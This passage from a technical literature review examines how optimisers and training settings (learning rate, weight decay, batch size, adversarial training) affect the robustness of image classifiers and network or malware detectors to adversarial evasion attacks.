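The DCT has no meaning for traffic or malware features, whose order is arbitrary. But Ma and colleagues point out that an irrelevant frequency is a form of redundancy, since it lets one predict some pixel values from others. Detection features also have plenty of redundancy. For example, the logarithm of a flow's bytes per second equals the logarithm of its total bytes minus the logarithm of its duration, and an Android app that requests one permission may nearly always request another.

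The optimisers differ in this way only if the redundancy involves several features. If a single feature is zero in every training example, the gradient of its first-layer weight is also zero, and neither SGD nor Adam moves that weight. Redundant combinations of features are different, because taking the signs of the gradient can break the pattern it gets from the data. Weight decay must also be too weak to remove the surplus weights. A detector with 82 features has less room for redundancy than a network that reads the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the effect could be smaller.

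The attacker must also be able to break the redundancy in a real object. This is easy with images, but in a real network flow the byte rate always matches the byte count and duration. If Adam gave a large weight to a mismatch between these features, only an attack in feature space could exploit it. Tests limited to feature space could therefore overstate the advantage of SGD for traffic detectors. Redundancy that is only a common pattern in the data offers no such protection, because a malware author can request one permission without the other that usually accompanies it.

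Zaro found that broken identities did not cause the weakness of one Adam-trained traffic detector. There was no SGD-trained counterpart for comparison, so this result does not establish whether the optimiser contributed to the weakness.

Testing this explanation directly would take fairly little effort. Principal component analysis can find the combinations of features that barely vary in the training data. One would remove them, retrain to confirm that accuracy holds, and then perturb the inputs to networks trained with SGD and Adam along those combinations alone. If the Adam networks did not lose more accuracy than the SGD networks, the explanation would probably not apply to the detector, even if the optimisers differed in robustness for some other reason.

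### AdamW, Lion and Muon

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison of SGD, Adam and RMSProp under adversarial attack with standard training, or to test the robustness of the Lion optimiser. Lion moves every weight by the sign of a running average of gradients, so its update is closer to signGD than Adam's is. By the linear analysis, it should therefore produce similar surplus weights, but people usually combine Lion with weight decay, which shrinks them.

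The same analysis gives no clear prediction for Muon. Muon splits a layer's gradient matrix into separate directions and gives them all equal strength. In the first layer, directions absent from the inputs get no update, as with SGD. But a direction with a strength of 0.001 gets as large a step as one with a strength of 1, so frequencies that are faint in the data could get more weight than under SGD.

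*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD, Adam and Muon on ImageNet, tuning the learning rate separately for each. On ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and weather effects, Muon had the best mean accuracy, averaged over three training runs, for both ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small transformer. SGD beat Adam on ResNet-18, but Adam beat SGD on ViT-S.

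These corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular network, so the ranking may not hold under attack. Still, the ranking reversed on the transformer, which is a reason not to assume that SGD's advantage extends beyond convolutional networks. The reversal could also reflect a difference in clean accuracy, because SGD often trains transformers less well and the comparison uses accuracy on corrupted images rather than the drop in accuracy that corruption causes.

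Ruan and colleagues link Muon's result to larger margins. In the last layer of ViT-S, the mean margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. They also prove that Muon has a larger average margin than Adam at the same training loss in a simplified linear problem. Margins measure the gap in scores but not how quickly an attacker can close it, so they have the opposite defect to Lipschitz bounds.

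Newhouse and colleagues provide the missing half for Muon and AdamW. They trained 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that Muon reached a given validation loss with a lower Lipschitz bound when they used common methods of limiting the weights, such as weight decay. A Muon step with learning rate $\eta$ can raise the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the most it can stretch an input, by at most $\eta$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ removes $\eta\lambda$ times the current norm. The norm therefore cannot grow past the point where the two balance,

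$$\eta = \eta\lambda\,\|W\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|W\| = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

For example, the limit is 10 when $\lambda = 0.1$. AdamW does not control the spectral norm of its steps, so this argument does not apply to it.

They then attacked two of the networks, each with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The bound was 15.2 for the network trained with Muon and 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW. On 2,000 test images, the Muon network kept more of its accuracy as the L2 budget grew. This result cannot be credited to the optimiser alone, because the Muon network's training also explicitly capped the spectral norm of each weight matrix, while the AdamW network had only weight decay. Yan and colleagues attacked networks that differed mainly in their optimiser (SGD, AdamW or Muon), but all of those networks were adversarially trained.

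## Optimiser choice before and after adversarial training

Ma and colleagues compared optimisers only under standard training. Khoury compared SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under both standard and adversarial training. Khoury also proved that adversarial training removes the optimiser's influence for L2 attacks on a linear model, and the experimental results show whether the same is true in deep networks.

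### How Khoury scored the networks

The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network was ResNet18. Khoury trained 150 networks to choose the optimisers' settings and 40 more for the final test, half of them adversarially. The final test used one network for each combination of optimiser, dataset, attack norm and kind of training, so every score below comes from a single run.

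Adversarial training used PGD with L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and L2 budgets of 1.5 and 30/255 respectively. The final test used more PGD steps, several step sizes and 5 or 10 random starts, as well as BoundaryAttack++, a query attack. An image counted as misclassified at a given budget if any attack succeeded, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results.

Khoury did not pick one budget for the comparison, since any choice would be arbitrary for a network that never trained against an attack. The score is instead the normalised area under the curve (NAUC) of robust accuracy against the budget:

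$$\mathrm{NAUC} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{acc}(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon .$$

This is the average robust accuracy over all budgets from zero to $\epsilon_{\max}$. A network whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at a budget of zero to 0% at half of $\epsilon_{\max}$ scores 0.25. A network that is 25% accurate at every budget gets the same score, although the two would behave very differently in use.

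| Data and attack | Training | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | Adagrad | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | Standard | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, L∞ | Adversarial | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, L2 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| MNIST, L2 | Adversarial | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
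| CIFAR-10, L∞ | Standard | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | Adversarial | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Standard | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Adversarial | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

### Standard training gives no consistent winner

Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods (SGD with or without momentum) consistently produce more robust networks. One of these two methods comes first or ties for first in six of the eight rows, compared with about three expected if all five optimisers were equally good.

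The four rows for standard training do not support this conclusion. RMSProp clearly performs best against L∞ attacks on MNIST, keeping 22% accuracy at a budget of 0.2, while Adam, in second place, keeps 7%. Plain SGD ties for last in that row and is last outright against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, Adagrad is best and Momentum is last. The adaptive methods have a higher average score than the SGD family in every row except L2 attacks on MNIST, though their lead on CIFAR-10 is narrow.

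Ma and colleagues used the same two datasets and found that SGD did better in nearly every comparison. One likely reason their results differ from Khoury's is tuning, since they kept the network with the best clean validation accuracy, whereas Khoury kept the settings with the best NAUC on 5,000 held-out images. Khoury's scores estimate the most robustness each optimiser can give, while those of Ma and colleagues show the robustness engineers would get if they tuned for accuracy and never attacked the network. Most detectors are probably closer to the second case.

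Khoury also searched unevenly, trying 24 settings for SGD with momentum on MNIST but only five for each adaptive method. RMSProp had the best score in its row despite the smaller search, but each score comes from a single run, so even a clear lead could be partly luck.

In a smaller experiment, the ranking of optimisers changed with the settings. Wang (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble*, compared SGD, SGD with momentum and Nesterov momentum on small networks. The comparison concerns standard training because the training images were unmodified, although the paper presents its method as a new adversarial training procedure. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.01, the SGD network kept about 30% accuracy and the momentum networks about 20%. On MNIST, the order was reversed in the early epochs, with SGD starting at 18% and the momentum networks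 above 92% after their first epoch.

All three optimisers used a learning rate of 0.02 for 20 epochs. Momentum lengthens the steps, so plain SGD probably trained much more slowly, which would explain its poor start on MNIST. Wang also reports that higher momentum gave higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with plain SGD doing best there. The attacks were also weak, consisting of FGSM and PGD with only two steps and no random start.

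Wang's proposed defence sums the predictions the network makes with its saved weights from each of the last few training iterations. This raised the momentum networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 10 points and the SGD network's by much less, so it closed most of the gap between them. The number of saved copies made little difference. An attack designed against the combined prediction would better test whether the gain is real.

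### Adversarial training favours SGD slightly

Adversarial training raised all twenty of Khoury's scores. On MNIST it also narrowed the spread between optimisers, from 0.11 to 0.05 under L∞ attacks and from 0.08 to 0.05 under L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10 the spread stayed at 0.04 for both norms but shrank relative to the scores. Under L∞ attacks, the best score was three times the worst before adversarial training and 1.2 times the worst after it.

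Optimisers can differ more at a single budget than they do in these averages. On CIFAR-10, at the training budget of 8/255, SGD with momentum kept 45% accuracy and RMSProp kept 34%. On MNIST, at the training budget of 0.3, SGD kept 91.5% and Adagrad kept 83.5%.

The ranking is also more regular than under standard training. SGD or SGD with momentum is first or tied for first in all four rows, and Adagrad is last or tied for last in all four. In three rows, both non-adaptive methods beat all the adaptive ones. The linear theory suggested instead that SGD's advantage would disappear under adversarial training. Part of that advantage could still come from tuning, because Khoury could run only a reduced search for adversarial training.

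Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found a clearer advantage. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They trained each network for 110 epochs, divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 105, and kept the checkpoint that best resisted PGD.

| Optimiser | Clean accuracy | Under ten-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
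|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 82.83% | 53.78% | 48.22% |
| Adam | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
| AdamW | 81.68% | 46.58% | 42.39% |

Adam has the highest clean accuracy of the four optimisers, but under AutoAttack it scores 4.5 points lower than SGD with momentum, and AdamW scores 6.1 points lower than SGD with momentum. Two variants of SGD that subtract the mean from each gradient perform about as well as SGD with momentum.

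Pang and colleagues tested Adam and AdamW at only one starting learning rate, 0.0001, so a better rate might have closed some of the gap. AdamW may also have had almost no weight decay, because each step shrinks a weight by only a fraction $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the decay strength. If Pang and colleagues kept their default $\lambda = 0.0005$, a weight that the loss does not affect would shrink by only 0.2% over the first 100 epochs (39,100 steps). With SGD's learning rate of 0.1, the same weight would shrink by 86%, or more with momentum. According to the linear analysis of Ma and colleagues, adaptive methods build up fragility in these unconstrained weights.

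### Weight decay and schedule can matter as much as the optimiser

Pang and colleagues found that weight decay had a large effect on robustness. They used SGD to train WRN-34-10, a wider and deeper residual network than ResNet-18. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, a change about as large as the difference between AdamW and SGD on ResNet-18. Clean accuracy barely changed, and it was highest at 0.0002, where accuracy under AutoAttack was only 48.72%. Tuning weight decay on clean data would therefore have left accuracy under AutoAttack about 3.5 points lower than at 0.0005.

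With less weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. Overfitting in adversarial training, called robust overfitting, means that accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Pang and colleagues also plotted slices through the decision boundary, and the boundary lay further from the images when weight decay was 0.0005.

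Published defences differed in these same settings. Across 21 methods that Pang and colleagues tabulated, starting learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and weight decay took three values. Most methods used SGD with momentum. Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. On a larger residual network, WRN-34-20, changing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.59% to 54.39%. Researchers comparing two defences or two optimisers could easily mistake a gain of this size for evidence of a better method.

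The learning rate also has to suit the batch size. With batches of 512 and a rate of 0.1, WRN-34-10 had 50.17% accuracy under PGD. Raising the rate to 0.4, in proportion to the batch size, increased this accuracy to 55.49%, with clean accuracy again almost unchanged.

Other changes to the schedule had smaller effects. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.4 points. Stopping the inner attack early, so that the network trained on weaker adversarial examples, raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowered accuracy by less than one point under PGD but by about two points or more under AutoAttack, so an evaluation with PGD alone would have made the trade-off look favourable.

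Pang and colleagues caution that these findings may not generalise to other datasets. The safest lesson for detectors is that a fair comparison must tune each optimiser's learning rate and weight decay separately, based on performance under attack and not only on clean data.

### Adversarial training with Muon and on transformers

Yan and colleagues adversarially trained networks with SGD, AdamW and Muon and reported their union robustness, which counts an image as correct only if the network withstands L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. On the wide residual networks WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20, Muon matched or beat SGD, and AdamW did far worse.

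AdamW also did badly on the vision transformers ViT-B and ViT-L, sometimes collapsing to nearly random performance, while training with SGD and Muon was stable. Yan and colleagues tried to stabilise AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00005 and weight decay of 0.02, but the final ViT-L trained against L∞ attacks still performed close to chance. This is striking because AdamW is the usual optimiser for transformers, and Adam had beaten SGD on a small transformer in the corruption tests by Ruan and colleagues. An optimiser that suits an architecture in standard training may therefore be a poor choice for training it on adversarial examples.

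Robust overfitting can also occur with Muon, and networks trained against one norm remained specialised to that norm regardless of optimiser. This specialisation matters for malware detectors because an attacker may change a few features completely instead of all of them slightly.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to record which optimisers the most robust current models use. Results from Yan and colleagues and from Pang and colleagues favour SGD with momentum as the default for convolutional image classifiers, with Muon as a serious alternative. Neither group tested on traffic or malware data.

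### The sudden collapse of fast adversarial training

To avoid the heavy computation PGD requires, researchers have tried training on adversarial examples from a single FGSM step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that this can work if each perturbation starts from a random point inside the budget. They also described a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training data.

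They trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM | Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM | Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
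| Seven-step PGD | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training took about 12 minutes and PGD training took 69 minutes. The two collapsed networks have normal clean accuracy, and one has the highest in the table, so a test on unmodified data would not reveal the failure.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to a narrow set of perturbations. A step of $\epsilon$ from zero changes each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, unless its gradient is zero. The network never trains on smaller changes, so errors on them don't add to its training loss. A step of $2\epsilon$ has the same effect from any random start, because clipping puts every pixel on the edge of the budget. With a step of $1.25\epsilon$, the best in the table, about three-eighths of the pixels end up inside that edge.

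*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives evidence against this account and instead attributes the collapse to perturbations that are too large in L2 norm. At a budget of 8/255, a random start followed by a step of $1.25\epsilon$ produces perturbations about as large as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and training with that plain step gave the same robustness without a random start. Plain FGSM never produces intermediate changes, so they cannot be essential. However, training with shorter steps covers less of the region the budget allows, which matters more at larger budgets.

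The training images also affect when training collapses. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) triggered a collapse in ResNet-18 by raising the step size to 14/255. In runs on different subsets of CIFAR-10 with increasing step sizes, training collapsed first on the subsets whose images had large gradients. This suggests using smaller steps for such images, as the paper proposes.

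The learning-rate schedule seems to affect when catastrophic overfitting happens more than whether it can happen. Wong and colleagues raised the learning rate steadily to a peak and then lowered it to zero, which let them reach 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced this cyclic schedule with one that lowers the rate in stages, and planned 100 epochs for each of 25 random seeds. Catastrophic overfitting still occurred, but many of the runs it cut short beat the cyclic schedule. The short cyclic schedule may therefore work partly because it finishes before catastrophic overfitting begins.

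*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found collapses under both kinds of schedule. The best ratio of step size to budget changed with the budget, so the factor of 1.25 is not a safe default for traffic features.

Later remedies include learned starting points, reuse of perturbations from earlier epochs, and a penalty that keeps the gradients at clean and perturbed inputs similar. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these and argues that they do not adequately explain the mechanism. A simpler safeguard is to run PGD on a small batch during training and stop when accuracy drops. Wong and colleagues used this to recover 38.86% accuracy under PGD for the FGSM network with a zero start, but its clean accuracy fell to 71.14%.

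None of these experiments varies the outer optimiser, so it remains unknown whether Adam makes the collapse more or less likely than SGD. Anyone who trains a detector on FGSM examples can use the same PGD check, whichever optimiser updates the weights.

### Fine-tuning an existing network

Fine-tuning a trained network on adversarial examples takes less computation than adversarial training from scratch. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) proposes a learning rate schedule that starts low, rises slowly and then falls fast. The rationale is that a suitable schedule reduces overfitting enough to make adversarial training from scratch unnecessary.

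There is little evidence on which optimiser to use when fine-tuning a network for adversarial robustness. *Role of Optimizer on Network Fine-tuning for Adversarial Robustness (Student Abstract)* (Agarwal, Vatsa and Singh, 2021) reports that a few steps of fine-tuning made networks more robust on Fashion-MNIST and part of ImageNet. The study covered several optimisers, but its abstract does not rank them. *Robustness Against Gradient Based Attacks Through Cost Effective Network Fine-Tuning* (Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning VGG and ResNet image classifiers without knowing the original optimiser, batch size or learning rate, and reports significant gains against several gradient attacks. This method would suit a company that buys a detector without knowing how the vendor trained it, but the results do not show whether a network first trained with SGD ends up more robust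 than one first trained with Adam.

The optimiser rankings from full adversarial training may not hold for fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning, warns that training dynamics seen from random starting weights do not necessarily carry over to pre-trained networks. It also tunes the settings of each configuration, whereas the earlier robustness benchmarks it cites used the same settings for all configurations. A similar design could test whether AdamW's weakness in adversarial training persists in fine-tuning.

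## Learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size under black-box attack

Most of the comparisons so far used white-box attacks, which few real intruders could run. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured how four SGD settings affect robustness to the two kinds of black-box attack, transfer and query. They found that a lower learning rate made image classifiers much harder to fool by transfer but easier to fool by queries.

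### One network, one setting at a time

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images for up to 200 epochs. Their default settings were a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. They changed one setting at a time and averaged each result over three training runs.

Both attacks used 1,000 test images and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack, Common Weakness, builds each adversarial example against ten substitute networks with various architectures, all trained with default settings. It searches for changes that lie in a flat region of high loss, because these are more likely to fool another network. The query attack, SquareAttack, tries square-shaped changes at random positions and keeps those that bring the network's scores closer to a mistake. In these tests it stopped after 500 queries.

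| Setting changed | Value | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| | 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| | 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| | 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |
| Weight decay | 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| | 0.0005 (default) | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| | 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Momentum | 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
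| | 0.9 (default) | 95% | 0% | 29% |
| | 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
| Batch size | 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| | 128 (default) | 95% | 0% | 34% |
| | 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

The learning rate had the largest effect. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy by 48 points under the transfer attack, but lowered it by 13 points under the query attack and 12 points on clean images. Nearly all the gain against the transfer attack came at rates below 0.01. Very low weight decay and very large batches also helped against the transfer attack, while momentum made almost no difference.

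The results under the query attack are noisy. The default configuration appears in all four experiments, and its accuracy under that attack was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%, so differences of less than about eight points in the last column mean little. Zimmer and Karame conclude that more weight decay and smaller batches improve robustness to queries, but their results for single networks do not show this clearly. For example, batches of 32 and 1,024 both gave 36% accuracy. The drop at very low learning rates is large enough to take seriously.

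Low learning rates and large batches both limit how far the weights move in a fixed number of epochs, so the greater robustness to transfer attacks might reflect incomplete training. Clean accuracy did fall as this robustness rose. But low clean accuracy alone does not make a network robust, since the network trained with a weight decay of 0.01 was only 79% accurate on clean images and just 11% accurate under the transfer attack.

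On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 produced a smaller gain and larger losses. Accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 11% to 20%, but accuracy under the query attack fell from 34% to 12%, and clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

### Several networks that vote together

Zimmer and Karame also tested ensembles that average the output scores of three, five or seven networks. The networks in an ensemble either all trained on the full data, starting from different random weights, or each trained on a separate part of the data.

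| System | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Seven networks, all data | 0.1 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| | 0.001 | 92% | 28% | 35% |
| Seven networks, separate parts | 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| | 0.001 | 74% | 67% | 29% |

Averaging seven networks trained on the same data helped against query attacks but not against transfer attacks. Splitting the data among the networks helped against both, even at the default learning rate, but lowered clean accuracy by nine points. At that rate, accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 7% with three parts to 45% with five and 63% with seven. Dividing the classes unevenly between the parts usually had less effect than changing the number of parts.

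Zimmer and Karame attribute the benefit of splitting to greater diversity among the networks and to less smooth loss surfaces. Each network also trained on a seventh of the data, so it received about a seventh as many weight updates per epoch. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

Zimmer and Karame report their largest improvements, 64 points against transfer attacks and 28 against query attacks, for ensembles trained on separate parts of the data. Each figure is the difference between a good learning rate and a bad one, and no single rate achieves both improvements.

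Robustness to transfer attacks and robustness to query attacks sometimes improve together. In an ensemble of five MobileNetV2 networks trained on uneven parts of CIFAR-10, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 raised accuracy from 12% to 54% under transfer attacks and from 34% to 42% under query attacks. Clean accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%. At learning rates below 0.02, accuracy under query attacks generally declined.

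### From the learning rate to a smoother loss

The proposed explanation starts with sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the trained weights move slightly. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a loss with a single weight and constant curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. The steps converge only if

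$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.0001 allows curvatures up to 20,000.

This limit is proved for a quadratic loss. For deep networks, Zimmer and Karame rely on earlier experiments in which sharpness was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Other work that they cite links flatter minima to a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, and links the product of learning rate and weight decay to a smaller response to input changes. (Sharpness-aware minimisation seeks flat minima directly.)

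Back-propagation computes the gradients for the first layer's weights and for the input from the same term, $d_1$, so a loss that changes gently with the weights plausibly also changes gently with the input. Zimmer and Karame write the loss's curvature in the weights and its curvature in the input as proportional, without proof. They measured the input curvature at 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell. A network with low input curvature is called smooth.

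### Why smoothness should help against queries

An attacker who wants to raise the loss by $c$ must make a change whose L2 length is at least

$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $\sigma$ is the largest input curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved this bound in 2019 for a loss that is locally quadratic. If the loss has to rise by 1 and the gradient has length 4, the bound is 0.22 at a curvature of 1 and 0.125 at a curvature of 4. A smoother network thus guarantees a larger minimum change.

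The bound applies to every attack, including white-box and transfer attacks. It does not specify how many queries SquareAttack needs, and it measures perturbations in L2, whereas the experiments limited them in L∞. The claim that smoothness slows a query-based search is therefore an inference, although the measured results at low learning rates agree with it.

### Why smoothness might hurt against transfer

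Transfer depends on direction as well as distance. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for an L2 attack that follows the gradient of a substitute model. If the target's loss is roughly linear over the change, it rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon\, R\, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2,$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the target's input gradient and $R$ is the cosine of the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. A white-box attack has $R = 1$.

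Suppose that a smooth target has a gradient of length 4 whose cosine with the substitute's gradient is 0.25, while a rougher target has a gradient of length 8 and a cosine of 0.05. A white-box attack raises their losses by $4\epsilon$ and $8\epsilon$ respectively, but a transfer attack raises them by $\epsilon$ and $0.4\epsilon$. In this invented example, white-box and transfer robustness conflict, because the rougher target is twice as vulnerable to the white-box attack but less than half as vulnerable to the transfer attack.

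Zimmer and Karame present a proposition that a less smooth target lowers an upper limit on the probability of transfer. With $F$ for the substitute and $G$ for the target, the limit is

$$\sum_{M \in \{F,\, G\}} \frac{\xi_M}{L_M - \epsilon B_M\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma_M \epsilon^2} .$$

Here $\xi_M$ is the model's average loss on ordinary data, and $L_M$ is its smallest loss when an input is paired with a wrong label. $B_M$ is the maximum length of its input gradient, $\sigma_M$ is its maximum input curvature, and $S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. The formula holds only when both denominators are positive.

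The formula does not prove the proposition. A rougher target has a larger $\sigma_G$, which makes the denominator smaller and the limit higher. If its gradients are also longer, $B_G$ raises the limit further. Only a fall in $S$ lowers it, and the effect is modest. If $S$ drops from 0.25 to 0, the factor in brackets falls from 1.79 to 1.71. Zimmer and Karame adapt a 2021 result by Yang and colleagues, who used it to argue for ensembles that are both more diverse and smoother.

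Zimmer and Karame used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to compare the gradients of a substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with those of targets trained at various rates. The median cosine similarity was about 0.25 when the target's rate was high and approached zero as it fell. This supports the claim that low learning rates block transfer by making the target's gradients less aligned with the substitute's. It does not establish that lower smoothness causes the misalignment, because lowering the target's rate also widened the gap between the two models' training settings.

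Demontis and colleagues tested linear models, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware from the DREBIN dataset. They report that weakly regularised targets tend to have larger input gradients and to be more vulnerable to both white-box and transfer attacks. If so, reducing weight decay would make a detector easier to fool by transfer, the opposite of what Zimmer and Karame found.

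Both results are consistent with the formula, because less regularisation can lengthen the target's gradient and also turn it away from the substitute's. The change in length may matter more in small models, and the change in angle may matter more in deep image networks trained at very low learning rates. Demontis and colleagues also used a simpler gradient attack that was not designed for transfer. Their study is closer to malware detection, so it would be unwise to reduce a malware detector's weight decay based on CIFAR-10 results.

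### Tuning for both attacks at once

Zimmer and Karame next used a genetic algorithm to search for settings that resist both attacks. It tried 100 combinations of the four settings, favouring those with high clean accuracy and a high score under whichever attack did more damage. The researchers then chose the most robust combination whose clean accuracy was at most five points below that of the average single network. The table compares it with the default and with two established defences. One is JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from each image before the network classifies it.

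| Single network | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 95% | 0% | 26–34% |
| Tuned settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning improved robustness to transfer attacks by 51 points with no clear loss against query-based attacks, so improving one does not always reduce the other. It also lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Choosing the best of 100 noisy results tends to overstate the gain.

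Adversarial training did better than tuning alone by 18 points against transfer attacks and 38 against query attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy. It can take up to 40 GPU-hours per model, whereas a tuned network trained for an average of 41 epochs instead of 186. The 41 epochs exclude the hyperparameter search, which involved training 100 configurations. Adversarial training may be practical anyway for a small traffic detector, which weakens the case for tuning alone.

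The winning combination uses a learning rate of 0.129, which is not low, with weight decay of 0.00002, momentum of 0.87 and a batch size of 1,024. Its ratio of learning rate to batch size is about six times lower than the default, and its product of learning rate and weight decay is about 18 times lower. Both changes fit the proposed mechanism, since they should make the minimum sharper or the network less smooth.

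The best settings for other systems were quite different. For an ensemble of five networks trained on equally mixed parts of the data, the best settings the search found were a learning rate of 0.0017, weight decay of 0.005 and batches of 32. Copying one setting from these results without the others is therefore unsafe. Pang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay helped under adversarial training, which is another reason to retune whenever the training method or the expected attack changes.

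### An attacker who adapts

All ten substitutes in the transfer attack used default settings. Zimmer and Karame did not test an attacker who suspects that the defender used a low learning rate and trains substitutes the same way. A substitute's training can greatly affect the attack's success. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), adversarial examples from a substitute with standard training fooled a ResNet50 79.9% of the time at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The success rate was 19.5% when the substitute was trained with a strong form of CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another.

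But matching the defender's settings might not help the attacker. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks tend to transfer better from substitutes with a more stable loss, and a substitute trained at a very low learning rate could have an irregular one. The gradients of two networks trained at that rate might also differ from each other as much as they differ from those of a default network. An experiment that varied the learning rate of both the substitute and the target would show whether matching helps. Until someone runs it, the 48% at a learning rate of 0.0001 is evidence of robustness only to an attacker who does not adapt.

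The limit of 500 queries is also low. AutoAttack normally allows SquareAttack 5,000. With more queries, the accuracies would fall and the gaps between learning rates could shrink or disappear. A limit of 500 may be realistic for an intrusion detector that can block a persistent source. But SquareAttack needs the model's scores, which a detector may not reveal, and it changes neighbouring pixels together, which has no direct equivalent for traffic features.

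Zimmer and Karame report no white-box results for their tuned networks. The SGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Ma and colleagues kept less than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack at half Zimmer and Karame's perturbation budget. Networks trained at low learning rates probably also have adversarial examples within the budget for nearly every image, but the transfer attack fails to find them. This resembles gradient masking, except that the substitute's gradient, rather than the target's, misleads the attacker. If an attacker obtained the model, for instance by extracting it from an antivirus product, the protection could vanish.

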